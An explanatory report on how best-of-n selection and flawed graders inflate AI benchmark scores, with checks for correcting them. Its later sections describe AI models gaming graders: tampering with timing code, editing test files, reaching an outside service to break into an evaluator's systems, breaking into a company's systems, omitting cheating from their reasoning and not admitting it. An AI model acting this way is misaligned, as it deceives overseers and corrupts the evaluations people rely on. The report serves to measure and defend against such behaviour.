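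They also tested a *cautious* selector, which penalizes unusual answers. A second, small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When its prediction for a new answer is poor, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on, so the selector subtracts a penalty from the reward. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at 512 attempts.

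| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, and on BigBench-Hard it fell by nine tenths. The cautious selector made the fall much smaller but didn't generally prevent it. One version of the predictor network kept its peak accuracy of 82.2% at 512 attempts on GSM8K, but its training questions also came from that benchmark.

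On the two harder benchmarks, caution alone, which means simply preferring typical answers, beat both selectors that used the reward model, so the reward model must have been close to useless there, or worse. In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer near the top of 1,000, while the cautious selector ranked it 996th. The answer mixed up two people in the problem and used the wrong person's laundry in the calculation.

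That answer also lacked the special marker that the instructions required before the final number. Yu and colleagues think the reward model favors long, detailed answers whether or not they follow the required format. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from lost formatting instead of worse reasoning, and their figures don't separate the two. The reward model was also old and fairly small, although accuracy showed the same rise and fall on GSM8K with two newer small ones.

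*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern from a broad class of selection methods that rely on an imperfect reward model, including best-of-n. It proposes tuning the strength of selection to stop near the peak. Finding the peak requires some measure of true quality, so someone with only the flawed grader can't use this remedy.

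### Ordinary tests, judged by stricter ones

Programmers usually select code by running tests, which seem more objective than a reward model. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how reliable such tests are. They used HumanEval and a similar benchmark called MBPP, each of which has an extended version with many more tests. A model wrote solutions until one passed the ordinary tests, and the researchers then ran the extended tests on that solution. They collected at least 200 attempts per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, from models that included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and several much weaker ones.

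Some accepted solutions contained obvious mistakes. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a model's solution also cut off everything after the decimal point. The ordinary tests used only whole numbers, so the solution passed. Other accepted solutions failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. Accepted but wrong solutions also tended to be worse code, following instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct solutions did.

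Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those accepted. Since more attempts don't change that share, a weak model whose accepted solutions are right 75% of the time can never match a stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found that several of the weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts the weaker models were given.

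They suggest that weaker models understand the problems less well and so write fragile code that happens to pass. That may be true, but the pattern could also arise just because weaker models write more wrong solutions for the tests to let through. Suppose the tests pass a quarter of all wrong solutions, whichever model wrote them. By the formula from the last section, 97% of accepted solutions are right for a model with a 90% success rate, but only 63% are right for a model with a 30% success rate.

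Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests, but such problems were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the accepted solutions were right. The true counts may be higher, because Stroebl and colleagues counted a solution as right if it passed the extended tests, which can also miss errors.

#### When wrong answers carry a cost

A wrong solution that passes its tests can be worse than no solution, because someone may use it. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave 1 point for a correct solution, 0 if no attempt passed, and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a wrong solution that passed. They calculated the average reward for different limits on the number of attempts, without deducting anything for the attempts themselves.

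With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts. But when the penalty was small, the best limit was much higher for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval shows why the best limit can be so low. It treats 58% of problems as easy, with an 87% success rate, and the other 42% as hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accept every right solution and 25% of wrong ones. These numbers give the following results.

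| Attempts allowed | Tests report a success | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Reward, penalty of 1 | Reward, penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 56% | 11% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 82% | 64% | 17% | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 88% | 67% | 21% | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 95% | 70% | 25% | 0.44 | −0.31 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 72% | 28% | 0.43 | −0.42 |

Easy problems usually pass on the first attempt. If the first attempt fails the tests, the problem has an 83% chance of being hard, and on hard problems the tests accept more wrong solutions than right ones. By the third attempt, a newly accepted solution is more likely to be wrong than right. The best limit is therefore two attempts with a penalty of 1, and one attempt with a penalty of 4.

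Between one attempt and unlimited attempts, the reported success rate rises by 33 points but the true success rate rises by 16, so about half of the apparent improvement is false. An evaluator who used the same tests to select and to score would report a 100% success rate.

The models in this study are two or more years old, and current ones solve nearly all such problems on the first attempt. The same arithmetic applies to harder problems that current models solve only occasionally, if the tests for those problems are similarly incomplete. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people, but users often have to rely on model-written tests, which may miss more errors or reject good solutions.

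### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, a grader can check the final answer against a key and still accept a bad solution. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, asked three people with doctorates in mathematics to examine solutions that had passed such a check. The model Qwen3-8B had written up to eight solutions per problem. Rao and colleagues grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, and drew 100 accepted solutions at random from each group. The mathematicians didn't know which group a solution came from.

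They judged 28% of the accepted solutions to be wrong when two attempts were needed, 35% when three or four were needed, and 49% when five to eight were needed. Two AI judges examined larger samples of 1,000 solutions per group and found far fewer errors.

| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
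| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 28% and 49%, but it could explain the difference between 28% and 35%. Only one mathematician judged each solution, so agreement between mathematicians couldn't be measured.

Since all these solutions had passed a check of their final answers, "wrong" probably means in most cases that the reasoning was unsound. Another model, for example, was asked for the reciprocal of the decimal part of √2. The answer is √2 + 1, or about 2.414. The check accepted a solution that reached roughly the right number, then broke down into strings of unrelated words, and ended with 2.414.

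The rise from 28% to 49% comes from harder problems. These need more attempts, and their accepted answers are more often wrong. Raising n brings more of them into the set that the grader counts as solved, as also happened with the programming tests. For any one problem, as the last section showed, the share of accepted answers that are right is the same however many attempts the model makes, so an eighth attempt is no less trustworthy than a second.

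Accepted solutions often become training data, so these errors can spread. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. Sampling 16 solutions per problem instead of 2 gave them three times as many pairs, but the trained model's average score on five benchmarks was slightly lower (20.7% versus 21.7%). The extra data didn't help, though the drop is small and could have other causes, such as the added problems being harder.

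#### Does a high pass@n in mathematics show reasoning?

The number of attempts also matters in a dispute about reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after training on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach.

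Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@n gives credit for lucky answers. They proposed a stricter score that counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the reasoning are right, with an AI model judging the reasoning. By this score, the trained model stayed ahead on recent problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), even with a very large number of attempts.

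A model can get an answer right by luck on this exam, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A thousand random guesses would include the right answer 63% of the time, and a model that can rule out some values would do better. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to some of the hardest problems that the original models had solved. For most of those problems, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning.

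The two findings are compatible. Pass@n requires only one sound solution among hundreds, so a model can produce many lucky answers to a problem it can truly solve. Rao and colleagues' results fit this reading, since the mathematicians accepted about half of the solutions even in the hardest group. But that group went only up to eight attempts, and the share of lucky answers could be much higher on problems that a model solves once in 500.

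The stricter score has a weakness too, because AI judges miss many errors, as the table above shows. A judge that is merely too lenient would credit the original model for its lucky answers, which would tend to hide the trained model's lead. A judge biased toward the style of trained models would be a more serious problem, because it could create a lead that isn't there. Until people have read a larger sample of solutions from both kinds of model, a high pass@n on short-answer problems is good evidence that a model can produce the right number, but weaker evidence that it can solve the problem.

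### Translations, judged by people

Some of the most direct comparisons with human judgment come from machine translation. Translation systems often generate many candidates and pick one with an automatic metric, a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation. In one common method, *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, the system picks the candidate that agrees best with the others according to the metric.

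*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared the metrics' scores for such translations with human ratings. The metric that picked the translations overestimated their quality, as expected, but so did other metrics that played no part in the choice. Researchers train these metrics on similar human ratings, so the metrics' errors are likely to overlap. People preferred translations picked with several metrics at once to those picked with a single metric.

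The organisers of the 2025 shared task at WMT, the field's main annual competition, published a preliminary ranking based on automatic metrics and warned that it might favour systems that select among candidates in this way. The official ranking used human evaluation.

### Grader, difficulty and number of attempts

The choice of grader can greatly affect accuracy. At 512 attempts on GSM8K, adding caution to the reward model raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%, with the same model writing the answers. On BigBench-Hard, replacing the reward model with caution alone raised it from 1.7% to 22.1%. The selection rule also matters. A programmer who keeps the first solution to pass the tests never replaces it, so in the simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B the true success rate levels off with more attempts but doesn't fall. A selector that always takes the highest score can replace a good answer with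 a worse one that scores higher, which is why accuracy fell in the reward model experiments.

Hard tasks widen the gap for two reasons. When a model is seldom right, the grader has more wrong answers to accept, as with the programming tests and the mathematics solutions. The grader may also get worse at judging answers. By 512 attempts, the reward model had lost about a tenth of its peak accuracy on GSM8K, a quarter on MATH-500 and nine tenths on BigBench-Hard. BigBench-Hard also covers unfamiliar subjects, so these benchmarks differ in more than difficulty.

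The effect of n depends on the type of grader. With pass-or-fail tests, most of the overstatement appears in the first few attempts. In the simplified model, the share of problems with a wrong accepted solution is 11% after one attempt and 25% after five, and it can never exceed 28%. With a reward model, the overstatement can keep growing over thousands of attempts, though at a slowing rate. Evaluators therefore can't correct a best-of-n score by subtracting a standard amount. Five attempts at hard problems with weak tests can inflate a score more than a thousand attempts at easy problems with a good reward model.

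## What happens when the model games the grader?

In the experiments so far, graders made mistakes on honest attempts. The solution that cut off everything after the decimal point passed because the tests used only whole numbers, and nothing suggests that the model had this information. In grader gaming, the model targets the grader instead of doing the task. For example, it may look for a file that contains the expected answer, or change the code that measures how fast its program runs.

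The false accept rate depends mostly on the grader when errors are accidental, but when the model games the grader, it also depends on how good the model is at finding weaknesses and how long it can search for them. Scoring the answer again with the same grader seldom helps, because an exploit that worked once will usually work again.

### Why extra attempts magnify gaming

Suppose 2% of runs game the grader successfully, independently of one another. The chance that a batch of n runs includes at least one of them is $1-0.98^n$, which is 18% for ten runs and 87% for a hundred. Gamed runs often score highest, because the model's ability doesn't limit their scores. When they do, an evaluator who keeps the top run from a batch containing a gamed run will almost always keep a gamed one.

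For example, suppose honest runs average 40 points with a standard deviation of 10, and a gamed run always gets 100.

| Score reported | Honest runs only | With 2% gamed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Best of 10 | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| Best of 100 | 65.1 | 95.4 |

Gaming the grader raises the average score by about one point and the best-of-100 score by 30 points. On pass-or-fail tasks, a gamed pass scores no higher than an honest one, but pass@n still counts it as a pass.

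These figures assume that gaming is equally likely on every task. Gaming, like accidental errors, inflates a many-attempt score much less if only a few tasks are vulnerable.

The number of attempts can also be larger than it looks. An agent that can run the scorer 50 times before submitting has 50 chances to find a weakness in it, even though the evaluator counts one attempt.

### How often do models try?

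AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines five models on cyber tasks. In each task, the model has to hack a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task's scope. An AI monitor read the full record of each run and marked any such action. AISI didn't prompt any of the models to cheat.

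The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of attempted cheating for all five models, taken from AISI's charts. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with attempts in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%), GPT-5.5 (11.4%), Claude Opus 4.7 (9.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview (7.8%). With 475 runs per model, chance could easily explain the gap between the top two, but probably not the gap between the highest and the lowest. AISI found no clear trend between cheating and capability, and thinks that how developers train a model matters a great deal.

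These are rates of attempted cheating, so they can't replace the 2% in the calculation above. Many attempts fail, and some out-of-scope actions wouldn't improve the score even if they worked. AISI also reads the transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

That is reassuring about the published scores, though AISI can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed. The monitor can also miss cases, so the attempt rates are lower bounds. Rare undetected cheating affects best-of-n scores more than averages. If the model cheats successfully and escapes review in one run out of a thousand, the average barely changes, but a batch of 100 runs has about a 10% chance of including such a run.

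Asking a model whether it cheated isn't reliable. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they reported the action but called it allowed, which AISI says may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules. The models' written reasoning was also incomplete. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

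In the most extreme case, AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task, leaving it with no solution. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage or leak, but says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. When a task is impossible, a model can pass only by exploiting the grader or the systems around it, so giving it hundreds of attempts at tasks it never solves honestly is likely to produce false successes.

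### How often does it work?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, searched its old evaluation logs for successful cheating. Hamin and Edelman published the results in November 2025. An AI tool flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed each successful case. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, where the model finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the scoring. Both inflate the score without the model doing the intended work.

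| Benchmark | What the models did | Successful cases | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking-competition tasks) | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 3 by GPT-5, 1 by o3 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Looked up a later version of the code | 2 by o3 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Passed the tests without a real fix | 5 by o4-mini | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 tasks) | Caused the required effect without the intended vulnerability | Cases by Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o | 4.8% |

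All the shares are lower bounds, and they shouldn't be used to rank the models, because CAISI collected the logs for other purposes and some models had more runs than others.

Failed attempts were much more common. According to CAISI, all 14 models it checked on Cybench tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the test files, which had no effect because the scoring system restores the original files before it grades the code. The same behaviour would have produced false successes with a weaker grader, so a low rate of successful cheating can reflect good test design as much as good model behaviour.

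CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit known vulnerabilities in web software. To prove that an exploit works, the agent has to cause a specific effect on a target server, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that used the vulnerability to trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server had gone down, so it recorded a success.

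If 4.8% of runs succeeded this way on every task, ten runs of a task would include at least one such success 39% of the time. But CAISI found that several models had exploited the same few tasks. If all the cases came from three of the 15 tasks, ten runs per task would add at most about 19 percentage points to the benchmark's score. Closing three loopholes would then fix the problem, whereas a weakness in the general scoring code would affect every task.

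The benchmark's developers found other shortcuts in the public version. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe a task in which the agent had to make a web application contact a forbidden server. An agent based on GPT-4o passed consistently, which was surprising for a fairly weak model on a complex task. It had contacted the server itself, and the grader checked only whether the server had been contacted. An agent can benefit from a flaw without looking for one, since the easiest way to pass may not require doing the task, so the line between gaming and accidental error isn't always sharp.

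On nine other tasks, agents had to make a database run a command that causes a delay. The grader looked for the command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing it in a part of the query that never ran. Zhu and colleagues now require the agent to extract specific data, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%. The harder requirement may explain some of that drop, because an agent could actually cause the delay but fail to extract the data.

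### Three time horizons for one model

METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. It normally counts a cheating run as a failure. METR (2026) reported in June that this choice had made its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to interpret.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard agent setup. On some tasks, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

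How an evaluation treats runs in which the model cheats matters. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds honestly in three runs, fails honestly in three and passes by cheating in four.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
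| Leave them out | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | Over 270 hours | None reported |

If the model had been unable to cheat in those four runs, it might have solved the task in anywhere from none to all of them. Its success rate without cheating is therefore between 30% and 70%, ignoring the random error from having only ten runs. Excluding the four runs assumes that the model would have succeeded in them as often as in the others. That probably overestimates its success rate if it tends to cheat when it gets stuck.

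By the same reasoning, 11.3 hours is a cautious estimate, as long as METR caught nearly all the cheating, and the figure of over 270 hours is closer to a ceiling. The gap is so wide partly because of the tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, its success rate never drops to half within the data, so METR has to estimate where it would by extending the curve far beyond the data. Leaving out the cheating runs also left several informative long tasks with no data, which helps explain an interval that reaches 11,400 hours.

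METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

How cheating is scored can also change how models rank. Transformer notes that the 11.3-hour figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating runs as successes would put it far ahead of both. The rate of cheating varies with the test, since the same model had only the second-highest rate in AISI's study. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can influence the rate.

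### When the goal is a higher number

Tasks that reward the fastest program or the highest score are especially exposed to gaming, because there is no obvious point at which a result becomes wrong. METR found such gaming in 2025 when it tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench. One task is to speed up a *kernel*, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). According to OpenAI's summary in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. In some cases, it replaced the timing functions so that they recorded almost no running time.

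Across all of METR's tasks, o3 tried to game the grader in only about 1% of runs, so ten runs would include an attempt about 10% of the time. But five of the 24 kernel runs were tampered with, and by Chen and colleagues' formula, a random batch of ten of those 24 would include at least one tampered run 95% of the time. The overall rate would therefore greatly understate how often tampering could affect the best-of-ten score on this task. METR avoided the problem by giving successful hacks a score of zero.

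A short independent project tried to reduce gaming on another RE-Bench task, in which the agent must speed up a training script without changing the model it produces. The agent could game the task by skipping the training and copying the finished model. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that o3 gamed the task in all ten runs. Telling it not to copy the model made no difference, and neither did much more detailed instructions. Adding a sentence warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced gaming to three runs in ten.

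The drop from ten to three is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the four prompt changes the project tried. The classification is less certain, because it came from an AI judge that the author had checked on only a few examples. But even if the warning works as well as it seems to, it would do little to keep gaming out of a best-of-ten score, because at a gaming rate of 30%, ten runs include at least one gamed run 97% of the time.

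METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the models know users don't want such behaviour and do it anyway. AISI is more cautious about intent, but an evaluator can decide that the score is wrong without settling that question.

#### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Automated search can repeat this selection thousands of times. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels and improve them over many rounds. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. Sakana claimed the kernels could run 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

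Outside analysts couldn't reproduce the speed-ups. An update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana then admitted the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory. In a number of cases, the flaw let a kernel avoid the correctness check. The newsletter Import AI (2025) mentions a Twitter user who found the problem by examining some of the kernels.

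Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a similar pattern on KernelBench, the benchmark that Sakana used. A kernel that does no work can pass if the evaluation code reads its output from memory that still holds a correct result. Such a kernel is also faster than almost any kernel that does the computation. In the terms of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, this is a heavy-tailed error, and stronger selection makes a worthless winner more likely.

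Sakana's search was large enough that it was likely to find a kernel that gamed the evaluation. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that Sakana's published archive contains about 30,000 kernels, an average of about 120 for each of KernelBench's 250 tasks. If 2% of kernels gamed the evaluation, a batch of 120 would have a 91% chance of including at least one of them. The paper compares its own kernels with Sakana's on 59 of the tasks. For each task, it starts with the fastest archived kernel that passed the correctness check and, if a review finds gaming, moves on to the next fastest.

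Sakana's researchers later ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). Some kernels appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster but had exploited loopholes in the benchmark. Without the tasks that had such problems, the average was 1.49 times, so including those tasks more than doubled it. If there were 40 of them, for example, their average must have been about 9.7 times. These results come from a different run, so they don't correct the February 2025 figures. They also don't show what the excluded tasks would have scored under a sound test.

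This kind of search can also spread an exploit. In each round of the new system, the language models are shown up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest, and prompted to write a better one. If a gamed kernel passes the check, it may appear as the best example, and the models may copy its trick in later kernels, so attempts are no longer independent. With four kernels tested per round and a 2% chance that each contains an exploit, the chance of at least one exploit in ten rounds is 55%. After the first, the rate of gaming can rise well above 2%.

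### Does gaming count as capability?

GPT-4o took down the CVE-Bench server by flooding it with data. An attacker who wants to shut down a website doesn't care whether the method used the intended vulnerability. From this point of view, a score of zero leaves out something the model can do.

But the task was meant to measure whether the model could exploit a particular vulnerability, and flooding the server with data provides no evidence of that. The skill matters because an attacker with a working exploit may be able to do more than stop a server. The run is also weak evidence that the model could shut down real websites, which often have protection against floods of traffic. Counting the run as a success would overstate the risk the task was built to measure.

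A shortcut matters for a risk model only if it would exist outside the test and cause the same harm there. Rigging the clock that times a program doesn't make the program faster, so it does nothing to speed up AI research. A published walkthrough is no help against a system that nobody has broken into before, but a real attacker could use one against an old vulnerability that the owner never fixed. Banning internet searches would make a test of that kind of attack less realistic.

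Some gaming is strong evidence of a skill other than the one being tested. A model that breaks into the systems around its test may be showing the skills it would need to attack a company or escape its developer's control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cyber evaluation. The Decoder describes this as an attempt to get a benchmark's solution, while a METR investigation published that August concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. In both accounts, the agents demonstrated that they could attack a real company, even though a stolen answer would not have been evidence of the skill the benchmark was testing.

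The best way to handle such a run is to give it no credit on the original task and record it separately as evidence about the other risk. A single combined score would hide which of the two skills the model had shown. A model that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the task without it, so the zero doesn't prove that the model lacks the intended skill. To find out, the evaluator has to close the loophole and run the task again.

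How often a model games ordinary tests doesn't show how good it is at gaming them. AISI's figures show how often models tried to cheat without being asked, and a model that rarely does so might be very good at it when asked. METR adds that a sharp fall in detected misbehaviour could be a reason for more concern, because future models may have learned to avoid detection.

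## Which checks separate better answers from selection and grader errors?

When a best-of-n score is well above the average, the evaluator has to work out how much of the difference comes from better answers. Six checks help, and each catches errors that others miss. All of them need a record of every attempt, including those the selector did not choose, and most need a second grader that makes different mistakes from the first.

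### Plot the scores as n grows

The evaluator plots four scores against n: the average over all attempts, the score of an attempt picked at random from each batch, the score of the selected attempt, and pass@n. They plot each one twice, once using the grader that selected the attempt and once using an independent grader.

Existing runs are enough to estimate how the selected attempts score with an independent grader. The earlier formula for the expected best-of-n score sorts a task's attempts by score and gives each one a weight. For this check, the attempts are still sorted by the selecting grader's scores and keep the same weights, but the independent grader's scores replace the selecting grader's in the weighted sum. In the earlier example, five runs scored 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90, so the average was 38 and the expected best of two was 56. If an independent grader gives the same runs 20,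 10, 40, 50 and 30, its average is 30 and its expected score for the selected run is 36. The selection gain is 18 points, of which 6 are quality gain.

The random-pick curve should be flat and match the average. If it changes with n, the attempts probably aren't independent, for example because they share files. A gap between the two graders' scores points to grader error if it widens with n, but a constant gap is harmless, since one grader may be stricter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) suggests subtracting the gap that existed before selection, but still reporting both scores, because the difference is meaningful only if both graders use the same scale.

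In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared an automatic check of final answers to math problems with people's step-by-step reading of the solutions as the number of attempts grew. Right answers with faulty reasoning inflated pass@n the most.

The curves don't show mistakes that both graders make, or what kind of error caused a gap. The independent grader also has to score every attempt, which takes little effort with tests but a lot with people, so Wang and colleagues cut two of their benchmarks to 100 random problems each.

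### Score the winners again

Rescoring only the winners takes much less grading, and it separates noise from lasting bias. The evaluator reruns the original grader without showing it the old scores, then runs an independent grader. The drop in the winners' lead after the first rescoring is due to noise, and any further drop under the independent grader is due to the original grader's lasting bias. The evaluator should measure each lead against the average attempt as scored by the same grader, because otherwise a stricter independent grader would make the bias look larger than it is.

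A test suite that gives the same result every time will show no first drop at all. This means only that its errors repeat.

The second drop is only as informative as the independent grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of three frontier models from different developers and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed that it was. The paper treats this panel as a stronger reference than the original judge, but not as ground truth. Because the panel and the original judge used the same rubric, comparing them can reveal errors in how the judge applies the rubric, but not flaws in the rubric itself, such as a criterion that rewards needless detail.

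### Ask experts who don't know which answer won

For each task, an expert sees the winner and a randomly chosen attempt, in random order and without scores. Both answers are for the same task, so differences in task difficulty can't affect the comparison. The expert should say which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, since the winner may be the better of two wrong answers.

This check can find faults that automatic graders share. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which software maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-Bench's tests.

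Experts who grade answers need a clear standard. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to reject a mathematical solution for a missing essential step, a logical error, a miscalculation or a misunderstood concept, and to ignore slips that didn't matter.

Expert time makes this the most expensive check per answer. If experts prefer the winner 75% of the time, about 30 pairs are usually enough to show that selection helps. If they prefer it 60% of the time, it takes about 200 pairs, or 100 hours of work at half an hour per pair. The experts also see only the answers, so they can't tell when a model has copied a good one.

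### Measure the false accept rate

To measure the false accept rate, the evaluator gives the grader answers known to be wrong and counts how many it passes. Wrong answers that the model itself wrote work best, because a grader may easily reject deliberately damaged answers and still pass the model's more natural mistakes.

Unsolvable tasks also reveal gaming, because any pass implies that the model cheated. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which uses impossible versions of coding tasks, frontier models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. The cheating rate on such tasks may overstate the rate on ordinary ones if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. But it's a reasonable guide for tasks a model can't solve honestly, which are the tasks where many attempts inflate the score most.

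The evaluator should give the model as many attempts at each unsolvable task as it gets at each task in the real evaluation. The share of unsolvable tasks with at least one pass then measures how often n attempts produce a false pass. The main difficulty is writing tasks that look normal but are certain to have no solution.

#### Correcting the success rate

If a grader accepts every right answer and a share f of wrong ones, the pass rate it reports is $p + (1-p)f$, where p is the true success rate. Solving for p gives

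$$p = \frac{\text{observed} - f}{1-f}.$$

With an observed success rate of 2.98% and a false accept rate f of 2%, the estimated true success rate is 1%. If f is 2.5%, the estimate falls to 0.5%, and if f is 3%, it is slightly negative, which is impossible for a rate. When successes are rare, a small error in f can therefore change the estimate a lot. Estimating a 2% false accept rate to within half a percentage point requires grading about 3,000 wrong answers.

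If the grader accepts only a share τ of right answers, the denominator becomes τ − f. Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct for imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is so large because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If none of the 32 had tested positive, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been below zero.

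AI judges have the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a dataset on which one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three labelled answers, and three of the four corrected results were negative.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In one example, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its raw scores are too high when the true success rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. If every answer were wrong, this judge would report a score of 30%. Even in that case, narrowing the interval to less than ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled answers. According to the paper's variance formula, when successes are rare, nearly all the uncertainty about the judge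 comes from the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, so labelling more right answers hardly helps.

For pass@n, the evaluator has to replace f with the chance that n wrong answers include at least one false accept, $F = 1-(1-f)^n$. The formula is exact if f is the same on every task, but the result is very sensitive to small changes in f. For example, if the measured pass@20 is 66%, the corrected pass@20 is 37% if f is 3%, 23% if f is 4%, and 5% if f is 5%.

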